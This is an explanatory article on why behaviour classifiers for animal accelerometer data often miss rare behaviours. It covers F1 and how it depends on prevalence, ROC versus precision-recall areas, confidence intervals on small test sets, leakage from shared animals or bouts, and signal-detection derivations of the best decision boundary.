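# Class imbalance and rare behaviour classes: why classifiers miss most of them and still recognise some

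## What a rare behaviour class is and how a classifier is scored on it

A behaviour classifier is a computer program that takes short stretches of motion-sensor data or video of an animal or a person and labels each one with a behaviour from a fixed list, such as resting, feeding or running. These behaviours are called classes. Biologists use classifiers to work out how wild animals spend their days without having to watch them. Some classes are almost always more common than others, which is called class imbalance, and classifiers usually do worse on the classes with few examples. But they recognise some rare behaviours as well as common ones, or better. Both results depend on how "rare" is defined and which score is used.

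### From a collar to a label

In *Acceleration Data Reveal Behavioural Responses to Hunting Risk in Scandinavian Brown Bears*, Clermont, Zedrosser and colleagues (2025) studied how the hunting season changes the daily behaviour of brown bears in central Sweden. They fitted two captive females with collars whose accelerometers recorded acceleration along three axes eight times a second. They filmed the bears for about 18 hours, marked on the video when each bear rested, fed, walked or ran, and cut the matching sensor data into three-second windows. Each window held 24 readings per axis, which the team condensed into 36 summary statistics, called features, such as means, standard deviations and correlations between axes. They trained a classifier to predict the label from these features, then ran it on 23 million windows from wild bears that nobody had filmed.

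*A Benchmark for Computational Analysis of Animal Behavior, Using Animal-Borne Tags* (Hoffman, Cusimano and colleagues, 2023) pools nine such datasets and defines the same task more generally. A recording is a series x₁, x₂, …, x_T, where each x_t lists the sensor values at one moment. The annotation for each moment is either one of C behaviour classes or "unknown". The classifier predicts the annotation from the sensor values, and unknown moments count in neither training nor scoring.

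The bears' 12,879 labelled windows included 6,758 of resting, 4,125 of feeding, 1,848 of walking and 148 of running. Running made up 1.1% of the data, a little over seven minutes. The imbalance ratio, which is the number of windows in the most common class divided by the number in the rare one, was about 46.

Most of this inequality comes from how the animals behave. A bear rests for hours, while the median running bout (one uninterrupted episode) that the classifier detected in the wild bears lasted six seconds. *Towards automated behaviour monitoring in wildlife* (Jeantet, Oosthuizen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 125 studies, adds that some behaviours are hard to observe, so they have few labelled examples however often the animal performs them. Cutting the data into windows can also make a class rarer. *Classification of behaviour with low-frequency accelerometers in female wild boar*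 (Ruf, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) used 30-second windows and labelled each one with the behaviour that filled most of it. Walking took up 5.9% of the observed time but only about 2% of the windows, because the boar mixed walking with foraging, and foraging usually filled more of the window.

Across the datasets of Hoffman and colleagues, a class's share of the data ranges from 0.1% (a polar bear pouncing) to 92.4% (a rattlesnake not moving). This range covers only the classes that were kept. Clermont and colleagues left out playing, fighting, shaking, scratching, swimming, tree rubbing and drinking, which together made up about 1% of their observations. Published scores for rare classes therefore come from behaviours that researchers considered frequent enough to keep, and they probably understate how much rarity harms classification.

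### Prevalence, class count and signal strength

A class can be called rare because it makes up a small share of the data or because there are few examples of it. The share is the prevalence, π, and the number of training examples is the class count, m. In *Mining with Rarity* (2004), Weiss says that a class covering 1% of a thousand entries is surely rare, but asks whether the same holds for 1% of ten million. The class has 10 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

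Neither number tells how much the behaviour looks like something else on the sensor. Signal strength, s, measures that: how far a class lies from the classes one could confuse it with. In the simplest model there are two classes and one feature, say movement intensity, which follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in both. If the class means are μ₁ and μ₀, then

s = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ.

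A cut halfway between the two means leaves 2.3% of each class on the wrong side when s = 4 and 31% when s = 1. Real windows have many features and the curves are rarely this regular, but greater separation between the classes still means fewer errors.

Each of these quantities can move while the other two stay put, as some invented datasets show:

| Invented dataset | All windows | Running windows (m) | Prevalence (π) | Signal strength (s) |
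|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 4 |
| Recording a hundred times longer | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 4 |
| Most other windows thrown away | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 4 |
| Loose collar that blurs the motion | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

A classifier trained on 10,000 examples of running has plenty of them, even though running makes up only one window in a hundred. Discarding enough of the other windows to raise running's share tenfold adds no new information about what running looks like.

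Imbalance, training set size and the complexity of the boundary between classes tend to vary together in field data, so artificial data are useful for separating their effects. Japkowicz, in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), varied all three across 125 artificial two-class tasks. When a single cut could separate the classes, even the highest imbalance tested, 16 to 1, did not hurt a small neural network's performance. With more complex boundaries, imbalance did hurt, and the harm grew with the complexity. Japkowicz also noted that too small a class does harm even without imbalance. *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) reports much the same for support vector machines. With a large training set, imbalance alone had very little effect, and the trouble on small sets came from having too few examples of the smaller class. These artificial tasks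 can't predict how a collar will perform, but they show that low prevalence alone need not hurt a classifier.

The number of windows in a class is not the number of independent observations, as *Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System* cautions. Its five-second windows overlap by half, so neighbouring windows share data. The bears' 148 running windows did not come from 148 separate runs. If the captive bears ran in bouts as short as those of the wild ones, the windows would come from about 74 bouts, all from two animals.

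### How a classifier turns a window into a label

A random forest, which 60 of the 125 studies in the review by Jeantet and colleagues used, classifies windows from their features using many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the standard deviation of the forward axis above 0.3?". At each step in training, the algorithm picks the question that splits the windows into the two purest groups, meaning those most dominated by one class, with each group weighted by its size. The splitting ends at leaves, and each leaf takes the label of the most common class among its training windows. A single tree is erratic, so the forest grows many (1,000 for the bears), each trained on its own random draw of the training windows and choosing from a few random features at each split. Every tree then classifies a new window, and the forest assigns the label that gets the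 most votes.

A support vector machine also works on features, but treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. For two classes, it finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between itself and the nearest points on either side. Since real classes overlap, training allows some points to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side, with a penalty for each. Only these points and those on the edge of the margin, together called the support vectors, determine the boundary. A function called a kernel allows the boundary to curve. With more than two classes, a common method is to train one boundary per class against all the rest and pick the class whose side the new window lies on most clearly.

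A deep neural network can skip the features and take the raw readings, which for a bear's window would be 3 × 24 = 72 numbers. In a convolutional network, the commonest kind in the wildlife studies, small filters slide along the recording and respond to short patterns, and later layers combine those responses into longer ones. One of the networks of Hoffman and colleagues has two such layers with 64 filters each, every filter seven readings wide. The last layer produces one score z_k for each class k, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

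p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The network labels each window with the class to which it gives the highest probability. Training starts with random filters and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gave to the true class, averaged over the training windows. Every window counts equally in this average, whatever its class.

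Random forests and support vector machines are classical classifiers, meaning that someone has to choose the features beforehand, while a deep classifier learns its own.

### Scores

To score a classifier, we run it on labelled windows that it did not train on and count how often it predicts each behaviour for each true behaviour. The table of these counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented example for 200 windows, with the true behaviour in the rows and the predicted behaviour in the columns.

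| True behaviour | Called resting | Called feeding | Called running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 144 | 6 | 0 | 150 |
| Feeding | 16 | 24 | 0 | 40 |
| Running | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 32 | 8 | 200 |

For any one class, the 200 windows fall into true positives (TP, windows of the class that the classifier found), false negatives (FN, windows of the class that it missed), false positives (FP, other windows that it wrongly called this class) and true negatives (TN, everything else). For feeding, TP = 24, FN = 16, FP = 8 and TN = 152. The scores follow:

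- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false positive rate, f = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

(Jeantet and colleagues give the numerator of accuracy as TP + FP, which is a mistake because false positives are errors.) F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier therefore cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything "running", or by using that label only once, when it is certain.

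| Class | Recall | Precision | f | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Feeding | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Running | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

With several classes, accuracy is the share of all windows that lie on the diagonal of the matrix, here 176 of 200, or 0.88. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three classes' F1 scores, here 0.83. Running has a higher F1 than feeding, even though it has a quarter as many windows.

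A classifier can have high accuracy and still miss every event of a rare class. Jeantet and colleagues give the standard example of 90 resting events and 10 feeding events. A classifier that always answers "resting" has an accuracy of 90% but never finds a feeding event, so its recall and F1 for feeding are both 0. Its F1 for resting is 0.95, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. This is called the accuracy paradox, and an early example dates from the 1880s, when a forecaster named Finley reported that more than 95% of a set of tornado forecasts had been correct. Murphy recounts how critics used other measures to show that percentage correct was the wrong way to score them.

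Ruf and colleagues' wild boar classifier was right on 94.8% of 1,200 test windows, but 1,017 of those windows were foraging, so labelling every window "foraging" would have scored 84.8%. The classifier found none of the 25 windows of walking and neither of the 2 windows of scrubbing, but it found 13 of the 17 windows of lactating. Rarity, which Ruf and colleagues mainly blame for the failures, can't fully explain the result for walking, because lactating was rarer still. Their other explanation, that many windows mixed walking with foraging, seems better. Average movement intensity is consistent with this, since it was only about 14% higher in walking than in foraging, whereas suckling young made a lactating sow move nearly twice as much as one resting on her side.

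Macro F1 guards against the paradox because it counts every class equally. Opitz (2024) notes in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that it still changes with class prevalence, because a class's false positives come from the other classes. A second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas give nearly the same score in the invented example (0.828 and 0.832), but Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that they can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. From here on, macro F1 means the average of the per-class F1 scores.

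Some studies report balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient or the area under the ROC curve. Balanced accuracy for one class is the mean of recall and 1 − f. The boar classifier averaged about 77% across its seven classes, but a class that the classifier never calls still scores 50%, and the average recall was 59%. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between calls and true labels using all four counts, and runs from −1 to 1. The area under the ROC curve applies to classifiers that output a score, which is converted to a yes or no by a cut-off called the decision threshold. The curve plots recall against f as the threshold varies. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing.

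A single summary score cannot replace the scores for each class, as the bear data show. Resting had an F1 of 0.98, feeding 0.93 and walking 0.92 (computed from Clermont and colleagues' published counts). Running made up only 1.1% of the windows but had the highest F1, 0.99. The classifier found 145 of the 148 running windows and mislabelled one other window as running. It would likely score lower on a new bear, because the training and test data shared windows from the same two animals, and often from the same bout. On wild bears, the classifier could no longer reliably tell walking from feeding, even though these classes had 1,848 and 4,125 training windows, and the team merged the two.

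## How F1 falls with prevalence, and how uncertain it is for rare classes

The F1 of a class depends on how well the classifier works and also on how common the class is in the test data. Take N test windows, of which a share π belongs to the class. A classifier with recall R finds NπR of them and misses Nπ(1 − R). The other N(1 − π) windows produce N(1 − π)f false positives, where f is the false positive rate. Putting these counts into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives

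F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a classifier finds 90% of running windows and wrongly labels 1% of all other windows as running. Here is what happens when it labels 100,000 windows from animals that run more or less often:

| Prevalence (π) | Running windows found | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 of 50,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 of 10,000 | 900 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
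| 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in every row. From the second row to the last, the number of false positives hardly changes, while the number of running windows falls by a factor of 100. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, plot F1 against recall and false positive rate for a class with 1% prevalence, and F1 drops sharply as soon as the false positive rate rises above zero.

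To reach an F1 of 0.9 with a recall of 0.9, the classifier needs a false positive rate of f = 0.1 × π / (1 − π). That is 10% when half the windows are running, but only about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 non-running windows, when one window in a thousand is running.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π(1 + R) shows why some rare classes escape:

F1 = [2R / (1 + R)] / [1 + f(1 − π) / (π(1 + R))].

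The numerator is the F1 that the classifier would have without any false positives. Prevalence matters only through f(1 − π)/π, the number of false positives per window of the class. If nothing else looks like the behaviour, the false positive rate f is close to zero, and F1 falls much only when the class is very rare. With the brown bear classifier's recall and false positive rate, F1 for running would still be about 0.95 if running made up 0.1% of the data instead of 1.1%. But this estimate rests on a single false positive among 12,731 other windows, and five would lower it to 0.83.

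### Separating the arithmetic from a failure to learn

Part of the slope in any plot of F1 against class size is therefore arithmetic. Rarer classes would score lower even if the classifier detected every class equally well. Comparing recall and f class by class removes this effect, because neither depends on π. Here are two invented behaviours that each make up 1% of the windows:

| Behaviour | Recall | f | F1 at 1% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
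|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Scratching | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Running and scratching have almost the same F1 score, but running scores low because it is rare, while the classifier misses half of all scratching however common it is. Scratching could have a weak signal, or its decision threshold could be too high. Lowering the threshold would catch more scratching but also produce more false positives.

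One can calculate the last column from existing recordings, either by discarding windows of the other behaviours at random until the class makes up half of the test set, or by putting its recall R and f into the formula with π = 0.5, which gives 2R / (1 + R + f). The mix of the other behaviours has to stay the same, because f is an average over them. If the classifier mistakes 5% of walking windows for running and never mistakes any other behaviour for running, f is 1% when walking makes up a fifth of the non-running windows and 1.7% when it makes up a third.

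A rebalanced score doesn't measure how far to trust a "running" label in the field, because that depends on precision at the prevalence found there. If one class still has a lower recall or a higher f than another, rarity may be part of the reason, since it can also harm training.

Few wildlife studies report enough for this comparison. Jeantet and colleagues found that only 24.8% of their 125 studies reported F1, and they recommend reporting the Matthews correlation coefficient and the area under the ROC curve alongside it. The Matthews coefficient also falls with prevalence, from 0.89 at 50% to 0.27 at 0.1% for the classifier in the first table. F1 is partly a convention, as there is little theoretical justification for using the harmonic mean (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023).

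### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall areas

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it changes with prevalence, unlike an ROC curve, which plots recall against f. Researchers disagree about which curve is better for rare classes.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because people misread specificity, which is 1 − f. The classifier in the first table has a specificity of 99% in every row, and it stays at the same point on the ROC plot, near the top left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. In the last row 92% of its "running" labels are wrong, but someone might take the 99% specificity to mean that its labels are 99% reliable. A precision-recall plot shows its precision dropping from 0.99 to 0.08.

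Many machine learning researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is also the better number for choosing between models when classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show mathematically that this is not true in general. The difference between the two areas is easiest to see by setting the threshold t at the score of each true running window in turn and averaging the results:

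- ROC area = 1 − average of f(t)
- precision-recall area = 1 − average of (1 − π) f(t) / q(t)

Here q(t) is the share of all windows that score at least t. Dividing by q(t) gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring windows, where q(t) is small. This is useful in some cases, such as when a biologist will check only the top hundred detections on video, but a class being rare is not in itself a reason to prefer this weighting. McDermott and colleagues also show that it can unduly favour improvements in subpopulations where the class is more common. With two herds, a model could gain more from improving on the herd that runs often than on the one that seldom runs.

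The two positions mostly concern different questions. A precision-recall curve suits someone who will act on the labels at a known prevalence. It is a poor way to compare classes of different rarity, because random guessing gives an area of about π, the prevalence. An area of 0.3 is no better than chance for a class with 30% prevalence but very good for one with 0.1%. The ROC area has a chance level of 0.5 for every class. In the two-class Gaussian model it equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so it depends only on the signal strength s. It is 0.76 for s = 1 and 0.998 for s = 4. However, it barely changes with the small differences in f that matter most for very rare classes. At 0.1% prevalence and a recall of 0.9, cutting f from 1% to 0.01% raises F1 from 0.15 to 0.90, but that range covers only about a hundredth of the ROC plot's horizontal axis.

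### How much ten test windows can tell

Rare classes also have noisier scores, because there are fewer cases to test on. In the invented confusion matrix earlier, the classifier found 8 of 10 running windows, a recall of 0.80. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true recalls reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 0.44 to 0.97. A classifier with a true recall of 0.44 would find 8 or more of 10 windows only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 0.97 would find 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With 80 of 100 windows found, the interval shrinks to 0.71–0.87, and with 800 of 1,000 to 0.77–0.82. Even if the classifier found all 10 of 10 windows, the interval would extend down to 0.69.

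If there are no false positives, a recall between 0.44 and 0.97 gives an F1 between 0.61 and 0.99. Feeding's F1 of 0.67 in that example falls within this range, so ten windows are too few to show that the classifier recognises running better than feeding.

The wild boar results are more reliable. The interval is 0.50–0.93 for lactating (13 of 17 windows found) and 0–0.14 for walking (0 of 25), and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But for scrubbing (0 of 2) the interval is 0–0.84, which is so wide that we can tell almost nothing about how well the classifier detects it.

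This noise depends on the number of test cases, not on their share of the data. Recording for a hundred times longer would nearly eliminate the noise but would not change the arithmetic effect of prevalence.

The intervals are calculated as if each window were an independent test, which makes them too narrow for most behaviour data. If the ten running windows came from two bouts, and the classifier either found or missed each bout as a whole, there were only two independent tests. Two successes out of two give an interval of 0.16–1.

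Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and tested for a difference in a way that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Treating windows as independent gave 5.4% false alarms without overlap, but 16.9% when neighbouring windows overlapped by 75%. On real recordings of human activity, that much overlap produced almost four times as many windows but less than twice as much information about which classifier was more accurate. False alarms were much more common when testing which classifier would do better on new people. In simulations where people and recording sessions differed, treating windows as independent gave 72.4% false alarms, while comparing one result per person gave 5.5%.

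### Classes that are missing from a test fold or an animal

Researchers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They divide the data into folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. A fold may contain only a few windows of a rare class, or none. Recall is undefined if the fold contains no true cases, and precision is undefined if the classifier never predicts the class, because each formula then divides by zero. The count formula for F1 gives 0 if only one of these happens and is undefined if both do.

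Forman and Scholz show how much F1 depends on the way researchers combine results from different folds. They trained a support vector machine to find a topic that made up 15 of 1,504 texts and tested it on four folds. Averaging the four F1 scores gave 69%, and computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 73%. Adding up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all the folds and computing F1 once gave 58%. On another topic, the classifier labelled no texts as positive in one fold. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall gave 68% if that fold counted as zero and 91% if the software skipped it, while adding up the counts gave 77%.

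They then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 was 80%. Only calculating F1 from the counts summed across folds gave an almost unbiased result. Averaging the folds' F1 scores tends to give too low a result because, in a small fold, missing one more case lowers F1 by more than finding one more raises it. With four true cases and no false positives, F1 falls from 1 to 0.86, 0.67, 0.40 and 0 as the classifier misses more cases. Averaging also penalises cautious classifiers that sometimes make no positive calls, so it can favour classifiers with more false positives.

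Spreading each class evenly over the folds helps, but that may be impossible when each fold must contain only whole animals, since some animals never show the behaviour. Even when windows are assigned to ten folds at random, a class with 20 examples will be missing from at least one fold about 79% of the time.

Studies treat missing classes differently. Shi and colleagues give a class an F1 of 0 if it is absent from a person's data and the classifier never predicts it. *Handcrafted Features Versus Learned Representations for IMU-Based Goat Behavior Classification* averages F1 only over the classes present in each goat's data. If an animal has F1 scores of 0.9 on two behaviours and no cases of a third, the first rule gives a macro F1 of 0.6 and the second gives 0.9. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities with wearable sensors, excludes classes with fewer than ten windows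 from some of its datasets.

The two formulas for macro F1 can also disagree most when a class is rare. For example, a test set might have 101 windows of resting and one of running, and a classifier might label every window as running except one resting window. Resting then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, and running has the reverse, so the F1 scores and their average are all 0.02. But precision and recall both average 0.505, so the second formula, which calculates F1 from those averages, gives 0.505. Opitz and Burst found that this formula is very sensitive to how errors are distributed between false positives and false negatives, while the average of the F1 scores is not.

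Macro F1 weights all classes equally, so noise in the rare classes' scores makes it noisier too. In the three-class example, uncertainty about running's recall alone could move macro F1 by 0.12. The choice of score can also change which classifier seems better. On one of their datasets, Shi and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between a random forest and MiniROCKET, a method that applies many small filters to the raw signal, but MiniROCKET's macro F1 was 13 to 18 points higher.

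### When training and test data share animals or bouts

Leakage makes a test too easy because the test windows closely resemble the training windows for reasons that will not apply to new animals. *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* (Wilson, Schoeman and colleagues, 2025) explains that cutting a continuous bout into windows and dividing them at random between the training and test sets puts near-identical neighbours in both. The classifier can then score well by memorising individual bouts.

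Overlapping windows make this worse. With windows of length L and a step of s between their starts, neighbours share (L − s)/L of their readings. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), increasing the step from 2 readings to 100 lowered average precision under random splitting by a median of 0.256. A longer step also produces fewer training windows, which may account for some of this drop.

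Leakage is a risk in most of the wildlife literature. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 119 studies and judged that 94 of them (79%) had not validated their classifiers well enough to detect memorising of the training data. In 56 studies, the only test was on a random split. Jeantet and colleagues found that 70.4% of the studies they reviewed used data from the same individuals for training and testing. These figures count risky procedures and do not measure how inflated the scores were.

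Testing a classifier on the same animals it was trained on can greatly inflate its scores. In *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data*, Ferdinandy, Gerencsér and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on dogs and wolves and found much higher accuracy with random splits than when they tested on an animal left out of training. The goat study cites work on beef cows in which macro F1 fell from 0.89–0.94 to 0.64–0.76 when the test cows were not in the training data.

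Leakage probably inflates scores most for rare classes. A classifier trained on hundreds of resting bouts can recognise a new one without training on other windows from that bout. But if there are only five bouts of running, windows from the same bout as the test window make up much of the training data for that behaviour.

The goat study offers only indirect support because none of its three classes was rare, with about 44,000 windows in each. In the classifier with precomputed features, testing on unseen goats instead of random splits lowered F1 by 0.034 for eating, 0.062 for rumination and 0.088 for "other". The hardest classes lost the most, but most of the "other" windows came from only six goats. Rare classes also often have few independent sources. It is unclear from these results how much of the drop for "other" came from having few sources and how much from the weaker signal of a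 mixed class.

Wilson and colleagues recommend testing on animals the classifier has not seen or, if there are too few animals, training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones. Testing on unseen animals removes leakage between individuals, but leaves fewer independent tests for behaviours that only some animals show. Seven of the 15 goats used for testing had no "other" windows at all, so recall for that class was measured on the other eight.

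## How rarity moves the decision boundary, and when a strong signal resists it

Even a classifier with an exact model of each behaviour's sensor signal would miss a larger share of a behaviour's windows when that behaviour is rare. Where the signals of two behaviours overlap, a window is more likely to come from the common one, so choosing the common label is right more often. The share of rare-class windows missed this way depends on the class's signal strength s.

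We return to the two-class model of movement intensity, with running as one class and all other behaviour as the other. We measure intensity in standard deviations from the mean of the other behaviour, so windows of other behaviour centre on 0 and running windows centre on s. Running makes up a share π of the windows. We assume that s and π are known exactly, so nothing has to be estimated from data.

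### The boundary with the fewest errors

To make the fewest errors, the classifier should label a window "running" whenever running is its likelier source. The number of running windows near intensity x is proportional to π times the height of the running curve, exp(−(x − s)²/2). The number of other windows there is proportional to (1 − π) times the height of their curve, exp(−x²/2). Dividing the first height by the second gives

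exp(sx − s²/2).

Running is the likelier source when this ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, the number of other windows per running window. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the boundary:

t = s/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / s.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same boundary for a person deciding whether a faint stimulus is present. Psychologists write d′ for s.

The first term, s/2, is the point halfway between the two means, which is the best boundary when the classes are equally common. The second term is how far rarity shifts the boundary from that point. Its numerator is 0 at a prevalence of 50%, 2.2 at 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%.

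Recall is the share of running windows above t, and the false positive rate f is the share of other windows above t:

- recall = Φ(s/2 − ln((1 − π)/π) / s)
- f = Φ(−s/2 − ln((1 − π)/π) / s)

As before, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−1) = 0.16. Recall is therefore above 0.5 as long as the boundary is below the running mean.

| Signal strength (s) | Boundary at π = 50% | Boundary at π = 1% | Recall at 50% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | F1 at 1% |
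|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.30 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With s = 2, making running rare moves the boundary past the running mean, and the best possible classifier misses nine out of ten running windows. With s = 6, it misses about one in eighty. For the loose collar in the earlier invented datasets (s = 1, π = 1%), the best possible classifier would find only about one running window in 50,000.

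Rarity moves the boundary less when the signal is strong, because the shift is divided by s. Each extra standard deviation of intensity adds s to the logarithm of the ratio between the curves. At 1% prevalence there are 99 other windows for every running window, so this logarithm has to rise by an extra 4.6 whatever the signal, which moves the boundary by 4.6/s standard deviations. A weak signal also has a shorter distance between the halfway point and the running mean, which is only s/2. As a fraction of that distance, the shift is 2 ln((1 − π)/π) / s², so doubling s divides this fraction by four. At 1% prevalence the fraction is 2.3 for s = 2, 0.57 for s = 4 and 0.26 for s = 6.

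Prevalence enters only through its logarithm, so a small gain in signal strength can make up for a large drop in prevalence. Solving the recall formula for s gives

s = z + √(z² + 2 ln((1 − π)/π)),

where z is the point on the bell curve with Φ(z) equal to the desired recall (0 for a recall of 0.5, and 1.28 for 0.9).

| Prevalence (π) | s needed for a recall of 0.5 | s needed for a recall of 0.9 |
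|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.01% | 4.3 | 5.8 |

If a behaviour's frequency falls from 1% to 0.01%, the classes need only 1.2 standard deviations more separation for the classifier to keep a recall of 0.9.

Geneticists face a similar problem when they look for the few genes that differ between sick and healthy people. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, give the same boundary and report that rare signals can be identified individually only if s is at least √(2 ln(1/π)), a limit that comes from theory for very large numbers of features. At 1% prevalence the limit is 3.03, practically the same as the separation for a recall of one half. Somewhat below the limit, one can still tell that some rare signals are present, but not which ones. By analogy, a year of collar data might show that an animal sometimes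 ran, but not when.

### Signal strength with many features

Real classifiers use many features. If each class follows a many-dimensional bell curve and the two curves have the same shape, the results above still hold, with s equal to the Mahalanobis distance between the class means:

s = √((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ list the feature averages for the two classes, and Σ contains the features' variances and covariances. The formula gives the separation, in standard deviations, along the weighted sum of features that best tells the classes apart. Landy (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory + Signal Detection Theory*, calls this weighted sum the Fisher linear discriminant. When the features vary independently within each class, their squared separations add up. Four such features that each separate running by 2 standard deviations together give s = √(4 × 2²) = 4, which raises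 the best possible recall at 1% prevalence from 0.10 for one feature to 0.80 for all four.

Landy also estimates s by working backwards from a classifier's results, converting recall and f into positions on the bell curve and subtracting f's position from recall's. The brown bear classifier's results for running give s ≈ 5.8. With that separation and a prevalence of 1.1%, the boundary with the fewest errors has a recall of 0.98, the same as the classifier's. Leakage probably makes this estimate of s too high.

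For the wild boar, we can make a rougher estimate of s by treating each behaviour as one class against all the rest and assuming that the classifier's boundaries were close to the best ones. The recall for lactating then suggests s ≈ 3.7, while the recall for walking suggests that s was below about 1.9, even at the upper end of that recall's confidence interval.

### When ignoring a rare behaviour is right

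For a weak, rare class, missing most cases is the correct answer to the question "which rule makes the fewest errors?" Here are three rules applied to 10,000 windows, 100 of them running, with s = 2:

| Rule | Running windows found | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never say "running" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Boundary with the fewest errors (3.30) | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Boundary halfway between the means (1.00) | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |

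The halfway boundary finds eight times as many running windows, but makes almost 17 times as many errors. Neither boundary gives a usable estimate of how much the animal runs. Counting the "running" labels would give about 1,655 windows with the halfway boundary and 15 with the other, when the true number is 100.

The answer changes if missing a running window is worse than raising a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as c false alarms, the boundary with the lowest total cost is

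t = s/2 + [ln((1 − π)/π) − ln c] / s.

With c = 99 and π = 1%, the two logarithms cancel and the halfway boundary is best. With each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 99, its errors total 3,142, compared with 9,900 for never saying "running". Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. But a missed bomb could destroy a plane, while a false alarm only means searching a suitcase. A biologist looking for rare attacks on livestock may be in a similar position, unlike one who wants as many correct labels as possible.

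Researchers have disagreed about whether the shift counts as harm. Xie and Qiu claimed in 2007 that imbalance hurts linear discriminant analysis, which fits the equal-spread model above to data, and supported this by rebalancing ten real datasets. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Do Unbalanced Data Have a Negative Effect on LDA?*, called the claim vague, if not misleading. They found that rebalancing raised the median area under the ROC curve relatively little and worsened the median error rate. This fits the model, since moving the boundary changes which errors the classifier makes but not the ROC curve.

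### Why a better algorithm may not help

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that when one class is very rare, even the best possible classifier often hardly improves on always predicting the common class. They measure the share of that trivial rule's errors, or of its costs, that a classifier removes. If the trivial rule is wrong 1% of the time and a classifier 0.4% of the time, the reduction is 60%. When both kinds of error cost the same, the reduction equals

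recall − f(1 − π)/π,

so each false positive cancels out one running window found.

They calculated this for two bell curves at three separations, chosen so that the best classifier removes 20%, 50% or 80% of the errors when the classes are balanced. At the two smaller separations, almost none of the benefit remained at an imbalance of 20 to 1. At the largest separation, the error reduction fell from 80% to 50% at about 10 to 1 and to 25% at about 50 to 1. No algorithm can do better with the same features, because the calculation already assumes the best possible boundary.

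Drummond and Holte's three separations correspond to s ≈ 0.5, 1.35 and 2.6, so the strongest signal they tried is only moderate. By the same formula, the best classifier at 99 to 1 removes 5% of the errors when s = 2, but 72% when s = 4 and 98% when s = 6. Drummond and Holte's argument is sound for classes that overlap a lot, but it doesn't show that classifiers generally fail when imbalance is severe.

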